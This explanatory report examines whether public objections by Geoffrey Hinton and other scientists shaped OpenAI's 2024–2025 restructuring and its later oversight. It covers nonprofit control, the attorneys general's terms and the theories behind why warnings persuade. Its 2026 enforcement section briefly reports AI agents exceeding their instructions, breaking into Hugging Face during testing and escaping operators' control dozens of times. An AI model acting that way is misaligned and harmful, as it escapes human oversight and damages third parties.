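# Does Public Criticism by Prominent Scientists Change How AI Companies Are Governed, Regulated and Funded?

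## What did Geoffrey Hinton and others object to at OpenAI?

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a charity. In 2019 the charity set up a business that could take investors' money, and kept control of it. In December 2024 the company proposed to end that control, and several well-known researchers objected in public. The most famous was Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who had received a Nobel Prize earlier that month. OpenAI revised its plan in May 2025, and when it completed the restructuring that October, the charity kept at least formal control of the business. Elon Musk was also suing OpenAI over the plan, two state attorneys general were already looking into it, and other campaigners had their own petitions, so the order of events is little evidence that the researchers changed the outcome. It is just as hard to isolate the effect of almost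 every public warning that a scientist gives about an AI company, whether the audience is a regulator, a legislature, an investor or the company's own staff.

### The charity and its business

OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Musk, worried about who would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Google owned the leading laboratory, DeepMind, and answered to shareholders. The 2020 version of OpenAI's articles of incorporation commits it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and excludes "the private gain of any person". Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter that Hinton signed opposing the restructuring, has the fullest collection of such early promises, though its drafters wanted the promises to look binding. Both sides agree on the mission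 itself. In a court filing of 9 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave the same goal as its one mission since its founding.

Donors gave the charity $130.5 million, far less than its leaders thought they needed for computing power, so in 2019 it created a subsidiary to raise money from investors. The charity's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors and employees signed agreements putting OpenAI's published charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

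OpenAI capped what its investors could earn. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, put the cap at 100 times the capital invested, in a statement printed in Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*. At that level, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that went to the charity. A cap that high would make no difference to an ordinary successful company. It mattered if OpenAI built AGI and became worth far more than any company before it, because most of the value would then belong to the charity.

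OpenAI had other safeguards. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the business, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Microsoft, the main investor, had no rights to AGI under its contract with OpenAI. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if the rival comes close to AGI first. When Altman testified before the US Congress in May 2023, he listed nonprofit control first among the features that kept OpenAI to its mission.

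### The plan of December 2024

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The PBC would run everything to do with AI. The charity would swap its economic interest for shares in the PBC, hire its own staff and do philanthropic work in health care, education and science. OpenAI's reasons were mostly commercial. Its rivals could offer ordinary shares to investors and recruits, and some investors had made their funding conditional on a simpler structure.

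OpenAI told its early critics that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" (Fortune, 2025) and that other AI laboratories, such as Anthropic, were already PBCs. Both points were true, but they didn't answer the objection. The charity would have survived with a great deal of money, but it would no longer have controlled the business. Anthropic had never been a charity's subsidiary, so no charity had given up control of it.

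The critics' fears were partly about who could sue if OpenAI neglected its mission. Some of the April letter's co-signers wrote in Tech Policy Press that the existing structure put the business's duty to the mission before any commercial interest, whereas a PBC has to balance the two. If a charity's directors neglect its purpose, the state can sue them on the public's behalf. A PBC's directors owe the public no duty that the public, or an official acting for it, can enforce in this way. Shareholders can sue them, and have an obvious reason to want more weight on returns.

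That is also why two attorneys general had a say. A charity has no owners to police it, so American law leaves the job to the state's attorney general. OpenAI's charity was incorporated in Delaware and held its assets in California, so Kathleen Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California both had authority over it. Either could have gone to court to stop the plan.

### Hinton's standing

Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. He spent much of his career on artificial neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between simulated neurons. He told WBUR in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) that most computer scientists at the time thought the idea was nonsense. Today's AI systems are built on neural networks. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and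 Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. Obsolete ranks him as the second most-cited living scientist.

Hinton worked for Google from 2013 to 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that he held back from criticising any company while he was there, and the magazine later wrote that he left wanting to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His warnings carry weight because he helped to invent the technology and no longer draws a salary from a company that sells it. He has no special authority on charity law, however, and his complaints about OpenAI's restructuring concerned promises and incentives far more than neural networks. Nor does everyone in the industry defer to him on AI itself. In October 2026 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked his record of predictions, and *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) covered Hinton's answer.

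### From a court brief to an open letter

Hinton first intervened through Encode, a youth-led advocacy group. On the day OpenAI announced its plan, Encode's lawyers asked the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit for permission to file an amicus brief, an argument from someone who is not a party to the case. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024) is dated that day, though some press reports put the filing a few days later. In a press release of 29 December, Encode (2024) added a statement by Hinton. He said that OpenAI had made safety promises and received tax benefits as a nonprofit, and that letting it "tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient" would send a very bad message to others. Hinton did not write or sign the brief; his statement was released alongside it, as Gizmodo made clear.

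The association with Musk was awkward because he owned a competing AI company. When Hinton joined the Not For Private Gain letter four months later, he said he was happy to see an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission "that does not involve Elon Musk" (NBC DFW). Page Hedley, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, wrote most of the letter with Sunny Gandhi of Encode and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. They sent it to the two attorneys general on 17 April 2025 and published it on 23 April.

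Not for Private Gain lists 35 people and two organisations as signatories. Press accounts of who signed are unreliable. SiliconANGLE (2025), for instance, named Bengio and two other researchers who are not on the list. Ten of the people had worked at OpenAI, at least seven came from law schools, and three were Nobel laureates (Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz). Only three were prominent AI researchers who had never worked at OpenAI (Hinton, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face). The letter was mainly the work of lawyers, campaigners and former insiders, with a few famous scientists adding their names, which matters when judging how much of any effect was due to the scientists.

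### The legal case against the plan

The argument starts from the charity's narrow purpose. Under *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware ruling, the people who control a charity of this kind have a special duty to advance its particular goals and protect its assets. An act that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is *ultra vires*, meaning that the corporation has no legal power to do it, even if disinterested directors approve it. *Not for Private Gain* argued that control of the business was the charity's main means of steering AGI towards the public good, and that handing over control would therefore be *ultra vires*.

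Hinton and his co-signers argued that the charity should not sell control even for a fair price. Earlier in April, a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofit leaders had petitioned Bonta to make sure that the charity was properly compensated. Hinton's group cited a California ruling that charitable gifts must go to the purposes for which donors gave them, and compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. They also cited a 2002 case in which a Pennsylvania court doubted that any premium could make up for a charitable trust's loss of control over the Hershey chocolate company. The case is a suggestive precedent, but a Pennsylvania decision isn't binding in Delaware or California.

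OpenAI's most likely defence was that humanity does better if OpenAI reaches AGI before its competitors, so whatever helps it compete also serves its mission. In response, the signatories pointed to reports of rushed safety testing, a broken promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team, and agreements that stopped departing employees from criticising it. But all of this happened under nonprofit control, which weakens it as evidence for keeping that control. The signatories saw this problem and replied in a footnote that when a company strains against an enforceable commitment, the remedy is to enforce it. Measured readers on either side seem to accept this as a legal argument, but it doesn't establish how much safety the nonprofit's control had provided, and so how much the public stood to lose.

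Much about the plan was also unknown in April 2025. The signatories listed six safeguards in a table and stated without qualification that the plan would end two of them, the priority of the mission over profit and the duty that attorneys general can enforce. A third, the charity's ownership of AGI, would lapse by default. The signatories relied on press reports for the profit cap, and they marked the independent board and the promise to assist a rival as "unknown".

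They therefore asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring in its planned form, preserve all six safeguards, and put 13 questions to OpenAI about the board's reasons, directors' financial interests and the terms of the new company. They also wanted changes to the board, because it had let the proposal get so far. They asked for a majority of directors with no financial interest in the business, a separate staff and budget for the board, prompt information from management, and the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision.

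### August 2025 and after

By the summer OpenAI was saying that the charity would stay in control, and the critics were no longer demanding that it drop the plan but that it disclose the details. On 4 August 2025 more than 100 people and groups published a second open letter. The people who drafted the first letter organised it with The Midas Project, a watchdog group, and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 philanthropic, labour and nonprofit organisations. Hinton signed again, as did Hart, Russell and nine former members of OpenAI's team, according to the organisers' announcement, Encode (2025).

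The letter put seven questions to the company. It asked whether OpenAI would keep its legal duty to put the mission first, whether the nonprofit would lose power, whether the nonprofit's directors stood to gain financially, and what would happen to the profit caps, the charter and the limits on commercialising AGI. The last question concerned the operating agreement between the charity and the business, which would be expected to show what "control" meant in practice. Futurism's *Demand and Deliver* quoted the signatories as wanting "at least a basic level of transparency". This request was more modest than April's and easier to check, since anyone can see whether a company has published such terms.

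In a Guardian interview, which HK01's *諾奬得主AI教父警告：奧特曼與馬斯克等人只顧賺錢 罔顧AI風險* dates to 3 November 2026, Hinton said that he did not trust Altman at all and that his own reputation gave him a responsibility to speak. He believed that Altman, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg understood the risks and would "rather have the money", as Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes him. He wanted an independent authority, modelled on the American drug regulator, to demand statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm before a company releases it.

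Two days later, Koopman (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' takes aim at Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg over 'dangerous' tech* that Hinton would not buy a used car from Altman, Musk or Zuckerberg. Hinton also said that he would have fired Altman, as OpenAI's board briefly did in 2023, though he joked that he would have waited until after a funding round. He made these comments a year after OpenAI finished restructuring, so they cannot have shaped it. Any effect they had was on lawmakers, voters, investors or staff.

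### What would count as an effect

The counterfactual effect of a criticism is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so one has to estimate it, usually from a similar case without the criticism. The OpenAI case has many rival explanations, which are other causes that could have produced the same outcome. When the April letter came out, Obsolete reported that Jennings had already publicly said her office was investigating, and that news of a similar inquiry by Bonta's office dated from January. The letter therefore cannot have started either investigation, though it could still have changed what the officials asked for.

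"Without it" is also ambiguous. It could mean the April letter without Hinton's signature, no letter at all, or no complaints from anyone outside the company. The effect is probably smallest in the first comparison and largest in the third, and people who claim that "the scientists" won or lost often switch between them.

The best evidence that critics influenced state officials would be a record of the officials' reasoning, such as correspondence, testimony, or conditions that match a demand only one group of critics made. Because the critics split over price, an official moved mainly by the California petition would have pressed for more money for the charity, while one moved by the April letter would have insisted on control. Evidence of influence on lawmakers could include a sponsor who cites the scientists, a clause that follows their wording, or a vote that shifted after they spoke.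 One can then check whether similar bills without the scientists' support fared worse.

The public is easier to study because researchers can run experiments. They show a scientist's warning to some people, chosen at random, but not to others, and attribute any difference in opinion beyond chance to the warning. To study investors, researchers usually use an event study, which measures the abnormal return, the part of a share's return around a dated event that the movement of the whole market does not explain. OpenAI had no listed shares in 2025, so evidence about its investors would have to come from the terms of its funding rounds or from the shares of listed companies close to it.

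Employees and donors leave less detailed records. A resignation letter that cites an outside critic is some evidence of influence, but people who leave over safety were often already worried by what they saw inside the company. It would help to know whether departures rose above their usual rate after the criticism. For donors, the test is whether the criticism changed where their money went. A foundation that funded AI safety work before Hinton spoke and increased its funding afterwards may have already planned the increase.

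## Did the objections change OpenAI's restructuring?

OpenAI dropped the central feature of its December 2024 plan, the end of nonprofit control, and the terms it accepted in October 2025 are closer to what Hinton and his co-signers wanted than the original plan was. Much of that change is hard to credit to the scientists, because both attorneys general were examining the plan months before the Not For Private Gain letter arrived, Elon Musk and a coalition of nonprofits were already fighting it, and OpenAI found a form of nonprofit control that its investors could accept. The critics have a better claim to have influenced one narrower term, which requires directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. But the closest request for such a rule came in a follow-up letter that Hinton did not sign.

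### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, 18 days after the letter went to the attorneys general, OpenAI (2025) announced that the charity would keep control of the business. Board chair Bret Taylor said the board had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. The business would still become a PBC, with the same mission as the charity, and the charity would own a large block of its shares. The one key difference SiliconANGLE (2025) found from the December plan was who would control the new company.

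In a letter to employees released the same day that nonprofit control was partly restored, Altman confirmed that OpenAI would remove the profit caps, which the critics had wanted to keep. He argued that the caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many.

It also wasn't clear what "control" would mean. In a follow-up letter of 12 May, Not for Private Gain explained that the charity managed the business directly under the 2019 structure, whereas a controlling shareholder of a PBC has much less power. It elects the directors and can perhaps remove them, but the directors run the company and have to balance the mission against profit. A director chosen by the charity has the same duty as one chosen by investors, so if the charity fired a director for favouring profit, the replacement might feel obliged to make the same choice.

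The follow-up letter therefore asked that the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, include a clause putting the mission above every other interest. It also asked for a way to enforce the clause, either by giving the charity stronger powers or through an equally independent arrangement.

OpenAI gave some of the details on 15 May, in a letter to Bonta published as OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The charity alone would appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale of the company or a change of mission. But OpenAI also said that the directors would balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and of others the company affects. Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI had conceded the choice of directors to the charity, but had not agreed that the directors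 must put the mission first in any of their decisions.

### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after California and Delaware agreed not to object. The states' conditions are set out in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), four of the campaigners then compared the result with the earlier arrangements. The table draws on all three documents.

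| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | Charity's board manages the business | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Charity alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them; a two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove them |
| Priority of the mission | Mission before profit in all decisions | Directors balance mission and profit | Mission alone counts in safety and security decisions; balancing elsewhere |
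| Power to halt a release | Charity's board and, from September 2024, its Safety and Security Committee | No provision | The committee stays with the charity and keeps the power |
| Oversight by the attorneys general | Over the charity and, through it, the business | Over the charity, but not the business | Over the charity's use of its remaining powers, and over the new commitments |
| Charity's stake | About 2% of equity, according to 2023 reports, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares |
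| Profit caps | Yes | Reportedly to go | None |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the charity | None by default | No special right |

Formally, the charity used to manage the business and now chooses the PBC's directors, who manage it. This power is weaker than it looks because, with one exception, the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring closed, so the charity's directors would mostly have been dismissing themselves. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only the charity. The charity's control also depends on a special class of shares, which its board can give up. The attorneys general get 21 days' notice before the charity consents to a change of control or mission, but they would have to go to court to stop one.

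The charity got a better financial deal than the December plan offered, though the jump from $30 billion to $130 billion exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI's valuation rose steeply in between. At October's valuation of about $500 billion, a stake of 9–19% would have been worth roughly $45–95 billion, so the charity's larger stake accounts for roughly $35–85 billion of the difference. Whether the charity did better or worse than under the old structure depends on what its right to profits above the caps was worth, and OpenAI has not published the figures needed to work that out. The warrant pays out only if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the charity a reason to favour speed in decisions where it is supposed to be the cautious party.

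The campaigners counted 20 concessions, which is roughly right. California's memorandum has 28 numbered paragraphs. The first 21 contain commitments, and the rest deal with conditions, disputes and signatures. One of the 21 only records that the charity must follow its own certificate of incorporation, and leaving it out gives 20. Delaware's list seems to be slightly shorter, judging by the paragraph numbers in the campaigners' footnotes.

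Still, OpenAI conceded little in some of these terms. One paragraph restates duties that the charity's directors already had under Delaware law. In another, OpenAI promises to "continue" its efforts to reduce risks to teenagers. The best-known term, the committee's power to halt a release, is based on a decision the charity's board made in September 2024, seven months before the scientists' letter. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the committee, said in an interview in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* that the agreements largely confirmed the authority it already had. But OpenAI must now notify California before making any material change to that authority.

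Some terms had no counterpart in the old structure. The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the charity's board must be available twice a year. The charity pays for any experts the state hires to review a major transaction. California also obtained a promise that OpenAI would keep its headquarters in the state. None of the scientists had asked for this promise, which reflects Bonta's own priorities.

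How much of the April letter did OpenAI accept? The officials approved a revised plan with a weaker form of nonprofit control, which meets its main request in part. The letter listed six specific protections, and the outcome is as follows:

- **Leaders' duty to the mission:** partly met, for safety and security decisions only.
- **Priority of the mission over profit and winning the race to AGI:** partly met, with the same limit.
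- **Legal enforcement:** partly met. The attorneys general can enforce the charity's duties and the new agreements, but the memorandum gives no rights to the other parties the letter had in mind.
- **Profit caps:** refused.
- **The charter's promise to assist a rival:** partly met.
- **The charity's ownership of AGI:** refused. Microsoft's contract no longer excludes AGI either.

The campaigners' table has a plain "yes" for the promise to assist a rival, which is too generous to OpenAI. The memorandum requires the PBC to publish the charter, which contains the promise, and describes the charter as the principles the PBC will use. But the promise isn't in the certificate of incorporation, and the campaigners concede in their commentary that it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

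OpenAI met the letter's requests about the board to different degrees. It came closest to meeting the request for better information, because the committee's chair may attend all of the PBC's board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive. It partly met the request for independence, since most of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies. The charity can use the PBC's staff, research and models without paying, though the memorandum gives the committee no staff or budget of its own. Not for Private Gain called for any director found at fault to leave, but the memorandum does not require any director to do so.

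### Other pressures on OpenAI

The letter may have influenced the decision, which came eighteen days later. Fortune reported that the signatories had also sent it to the charity's board, which made the decision. But several other pressures had been pushing OpenAI in the same direction for longer.

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI had published its plan and more than six months before the letter. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. In California, Bonta's office had asked OpenAI to answer questions by 8 January 2025, according to The Markup (2025). Bonta later said the investigation had lasted a year and a half, which would mean it began around April 2024 (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

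The Delaware Department of Justice's account gives the scientists little role. It says that Jennings had three aims from the beginning (priority for the mission, continued nonprofit control and fair treatment of the charity) and that OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Officials have an obvious reason to take credit for a good result, and they wrote this after the event. Still, the dates fit their account, and the officials could take OpenAI to court, which gave them far more leverage than people who wrote an open letter.

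The nonprofits also acted first, filing San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) on 9 April, eight days before the scientists' letter. The petition accused OpenAI of diverting charitable assets to private profit. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) put the coalition at about 60 members. Unlike an open letter, a petition of this kind obliges the recipient to respond, as the article noted.

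The petition also helps explain whom OpenAI meant by "civic leaders". In Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025), the petitioners had used exactly that phrase for themselves. OpenAI's reply to the petition, dated 15 May, calls them the "civic and nonprofit leaders who filed this Petition". OpenAI had also set up a commission to advise it on the charity's future work and said that it wanted to learn from civic leaders through it. Taylor may have meant to include Hinton and the law professors as well, but the phrase does not most naturally describe a computer scientist in Toronto.

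Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years, also sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaking the promise that it would remain a charity. In March 2025 the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to freeze the restructuring while the case continued, because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win. But she thought it a close question whether his donations had created a charitable trust, and she offered an early trial, so OpenAI might still have to defend the loss of nonprofit control in court.

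On 11 April, a group of former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief supporting Musk. They argued that nonprofit control had been crucial to OpenAI's strategy and had helped it recruit staff. OpenAI's letter to Bonta quotes the brief, but as praise for the structure the company had created in 2019. *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity, states that Bonta's office would not join the case but remained involved as the overseer of charities.

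Musk's bid for OpenAI may have mattered more than his lawsuit. In February 2025 he led an unsolicited offer of $97 billion for control of the company. Days later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the charity special voting rights, which could help fend off a hostile takeover. Not for Private Gain cited the report in its follow-up letter. If the charity's directors are loyal to management, giving them the votes protects management from other shareholders, including large ones such as Microsoft. So two months before the scientists wrote, OpenAI's leaders had a selfish reason to keep some version of nonprofit control, which makes it harder to credit the letter with the May reversal.

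OpenAI also gave up less in the reversal than one might expect. PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* reported that Taylor described the new arrangement as "extremely close" to the existing one, and that Altman said it worked well enough for investors that they were happy to keep funding the company. OpenAI had told California that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of its unusual structure. Removing the caps and issuing ordinary shares addressed much of that complaint. Preserving nonprofit control would have taken less outside pressure if investors did not much object to it.

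Musk's case reached a verdict only in May 2026, after OpenAI had restructured. He lost because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. It also does not indicate whether the scientists' separate argument about the charity's purpose would have succeeded.

### The rule on safety decisions

The strongest sign of the critics' influence is the change in the PBC directors' duties between May and October. On 15 May OpenAI was still telling California that the directors would balance the mission against other interests. By October, on safety and security matters, they had to consider only the mission and could not consider shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI put this rule in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where the follow-up letter of 12 May had asked for a clause giving the mission priority. The nonprofits' petition had concentrated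 on the charity's assets, so it is a less obvious source of the rule.

The terms do not fully match what the critics wanted, which was for the mission to come first in everything, including lobbying. Jennings's office also says it had sought priority for the mission all along, and a competent lawyer who wanted to bind a company's directors would think of using the certificate of incorporation without prompting.

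News reports linking chatbot conversations to suicides gave the officials another reason to focus on safety. In September 2025, after those reports, Bonta and Jennings met with OpenAI and wrote to its board. According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, they reminded the directors that the restructuring was subject to review and urged them to "amplify safety". This may explain why the rule covers safety decisions but not the critics' other requests.

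The follow-up letter is also poor evidence that scientists in particular had influence. Its five signatories were Hedley, Whitmer and Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, Nathan Calvin of Encode, and Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA. Hinton's name on the first letter may have made officials more willing to read the second, but there is no record of that.

Neither Delaware's announcement nor California's memorandum mentions the scientists' letter. When the letter came out, neither attorney general's office replied to Obsolete's request for comment. A lawyer in Jennings's office came closest to acknowledging it, telling the Financial Times that the charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". The April letter had asked that OpenAI keep the charter's promise to assist a rival, but the lawyer did not say where the idea came from.

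An official's silence about a letter is weak evidence that it had no influence, because officials rarely list the letters that influenced them. But Bonta has cited outside warnings on other occasions. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his office says that he and other attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI developers partly because of "warnings from insiders" in the industry, which it mentions alongside a series of security failures.

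There is no evidence in the record that the outcome would have been different without Hinton's signature on the April letter. Without the letter and its follow-up, the charity would probably still have kept the power to appoint directors, given Delaware's stated aims and OpenAI's fear of a takeover, but the rule on safety decisions might have been weaker or absent. It is much less certain what would have happened if nobody outside the company had complained. The attorneys general had started work on their own initiative, but the petition, the lawsuit and the letters all made it harder for them to accept the December plan.

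### Enforcement in 2026

The October terms have had one serious test, and there is little public evidence that they constrained OpenAI. Most of what is known concerns the Safety and Security Committee, which had four members when Kolter spoke about it shortly after the restructuring. He said the committee could ask for a release to be delayed until the company had dealt with particular risks, but he would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee intervenes often or never.

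In late September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what users had authorised, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The committee exists to make this sort of decision, but neither that report nor the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) mentions the committee. Beaumont attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. The week before, the company had also paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions. Executives were due to meet President Trump that week and much of the industry was calling for a slowdown, so OpenAI had plenty of reasons to be cautious without an order from the charity.

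The power to halt a release would in any case have done little to prevent the year's worst known incident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of experimental, unreleased models. But the committee also oversees safety processes during development and can demand changes to them, so the failure was within its remit. There is no public account of what it knew about the testing or whether it had asked for stronger safeguards.

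In a 2026 statement published by Economic Security Project, the nonprofits' coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, called on Bonta to revisit the agreement, citing OpenAI's expected share offering and new evidence from a high-profile lawsuit. Lia Russell of the Sacramento Bee reported that the coalition also asked him to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras Systems, which it regarded as self-dealing by senior people at OpenAI. If Bonta had taken up either request, it would have tested the charity's duties directly.

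The formal investigation Bonta announced in September 2026 was about cybersecurity instead. His office served a subpoena at the end of that month and sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper supervision. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

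IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state sued for unfair competition and public nuisance. In California, unfair competition covers unlawful and misleading business practices. Neither claim depends on a charity controlling OpenAI. The state could have brought both against the PBC if the December 2024 plan had gone through unchanged, so the lawsuit is not evidence that the concessions worked. However, the charity is also a defendant, which suggests that the state holds it partly responsible for how the business tests its models.

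Bonta blamed the break-in on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The scientists who signed the April letter had feared that commercial incentives would produce such a culture. But the alleged failures happened while the charity was formally in control and its committee had authority over safety, which suggests that keeping these safeguards was not enough.

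The complaint also casts doubt on how much the state learned from its new right to regular meetings. The memorandum promises Bonta's office "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. A year later, the California Department of Justice accused the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages about a few incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had engaged constructively with the office and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem found at every major AI laboratory, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

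California is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and to impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000, so an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more to the company. No court had ruled on the allegations when the state filed the case.

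## Why would anyone heed a scientist's objection?

An open letter has no legal force, so it can affect a company only by changing what other people believe or do. Experiments modestly support the idea that a scientist's name persuades the public. Reading a warning about AI makes people somewhat more worried, but when researchers varied whether a message about AI came from a scientist or a news outlet, the source made almost no difference. Famous scientists probably have more influence by drawing attention to a dispute and helping opponents find each other, which survey experiments hardly test.

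### Four ways an objection can work

People may heed a scientist who gives them information they did not have. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas argued that governments turn to "epistemic communities" when a problem is technical and officials are unsure what to do. He defined these as networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. His theory fits atmospheric chemistry better than OpenAI's restructuring. The attorneys general did not need Hinton to explain neural networks, and the case law in the Not For Private Gain letter came from its lawyers.

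A scientist can also vouch for a claim that others already make. In September 2026, well-known researchers backed a warning from an employee of the AI company Anthropic, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). One of them, Paul Christiano, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and to be made safe, so his support was more informative than a habitual pessimist's would have been. In December 2024, Hinton similarly vouched for an argument that Encode's lawyers had already made to the court. Such an endorsement is most informative if the scientist understands the claim and would have refused to endorse a weak one.

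Getting a question onto the agenda is different from persuading anyone of the answer. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered American voters. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Another warning about extinction adds little for voters who already think it likely, unless it makes them care more about AI. A Nobel laureate can do that indirectly, by giving reporters a reason to cover a dispute about corporate law.

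Media coverage also affects companies directly. In a 2008 study of boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005, the sociologist Brayden King found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott drew heavy coverage and when their sales or reputation had already been falling. Coverage can threaten a company's reputation even if few customers leave, and the damage may show in its share price. OpenAI was growing fast in April 2025, so it lacked the weakness King found in many of the companies that conceded. But it needed two attorneys general to agree not to sue, and headlines about Nobel laureates could make it more awkward for them to agree.

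Finally, an objection can help scattered opponents coordinate. People who dislike a plan often do not know how many others agree, and may hesitate to take on a large company alone. A letter signed by respected people shows them that others object too. By August 2025 the April letter's drafters were working with EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition of nonprofits, although the two groups had asked Bonta for different things that spring. However, the organisers did the recruiting, and nobody has shown how many people joined because Hinton had.

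### The cost of speaking

Readers learn little from a claim that people would make whether or not it was true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is behaving recklessly. If critics complain 80% of the time when a company is reckless and 60% of the time when it isn't, a complaint should raise the reader's estimate only to about 13%. Now suppose that critics lose their jobs for complaining, so they do it 50% of the time when the company is reckless and 10% of the time when it isn't. Complaints are now rarer, but one should raise the reader's estimate from 10% to about 36%.

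Hinton made a sacrifice of this kind when he left Google in 2023, though at 75 he could give up the job without much hardship. His warnings also cast doubt on the value of his life's work, which makes them harder to explain as self-promotion, but a sceptic could answer that calling an invention dangerous makes it sound important. He risked much less by objecting to OpenAI's restructuring, because he had retired and had a Nobel Prize, and OpenAI competed with his former employer. The ten former OpenAI employees who signed the April letter probably risked more, since they had friends at the company and many could expect to look for work in the same small industry. Such sacrifices and risks are evidence that a speaker is sincere, but a sincere speaker can still be wrong.

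People are more suspicious of warnings from those with a stake in the business. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic posted that the odds of human extinction within a decade were more than 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took the post for a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Hinton's estimate of 10–20% is no lower, but he doesn't work for a company that is about to sell shares.

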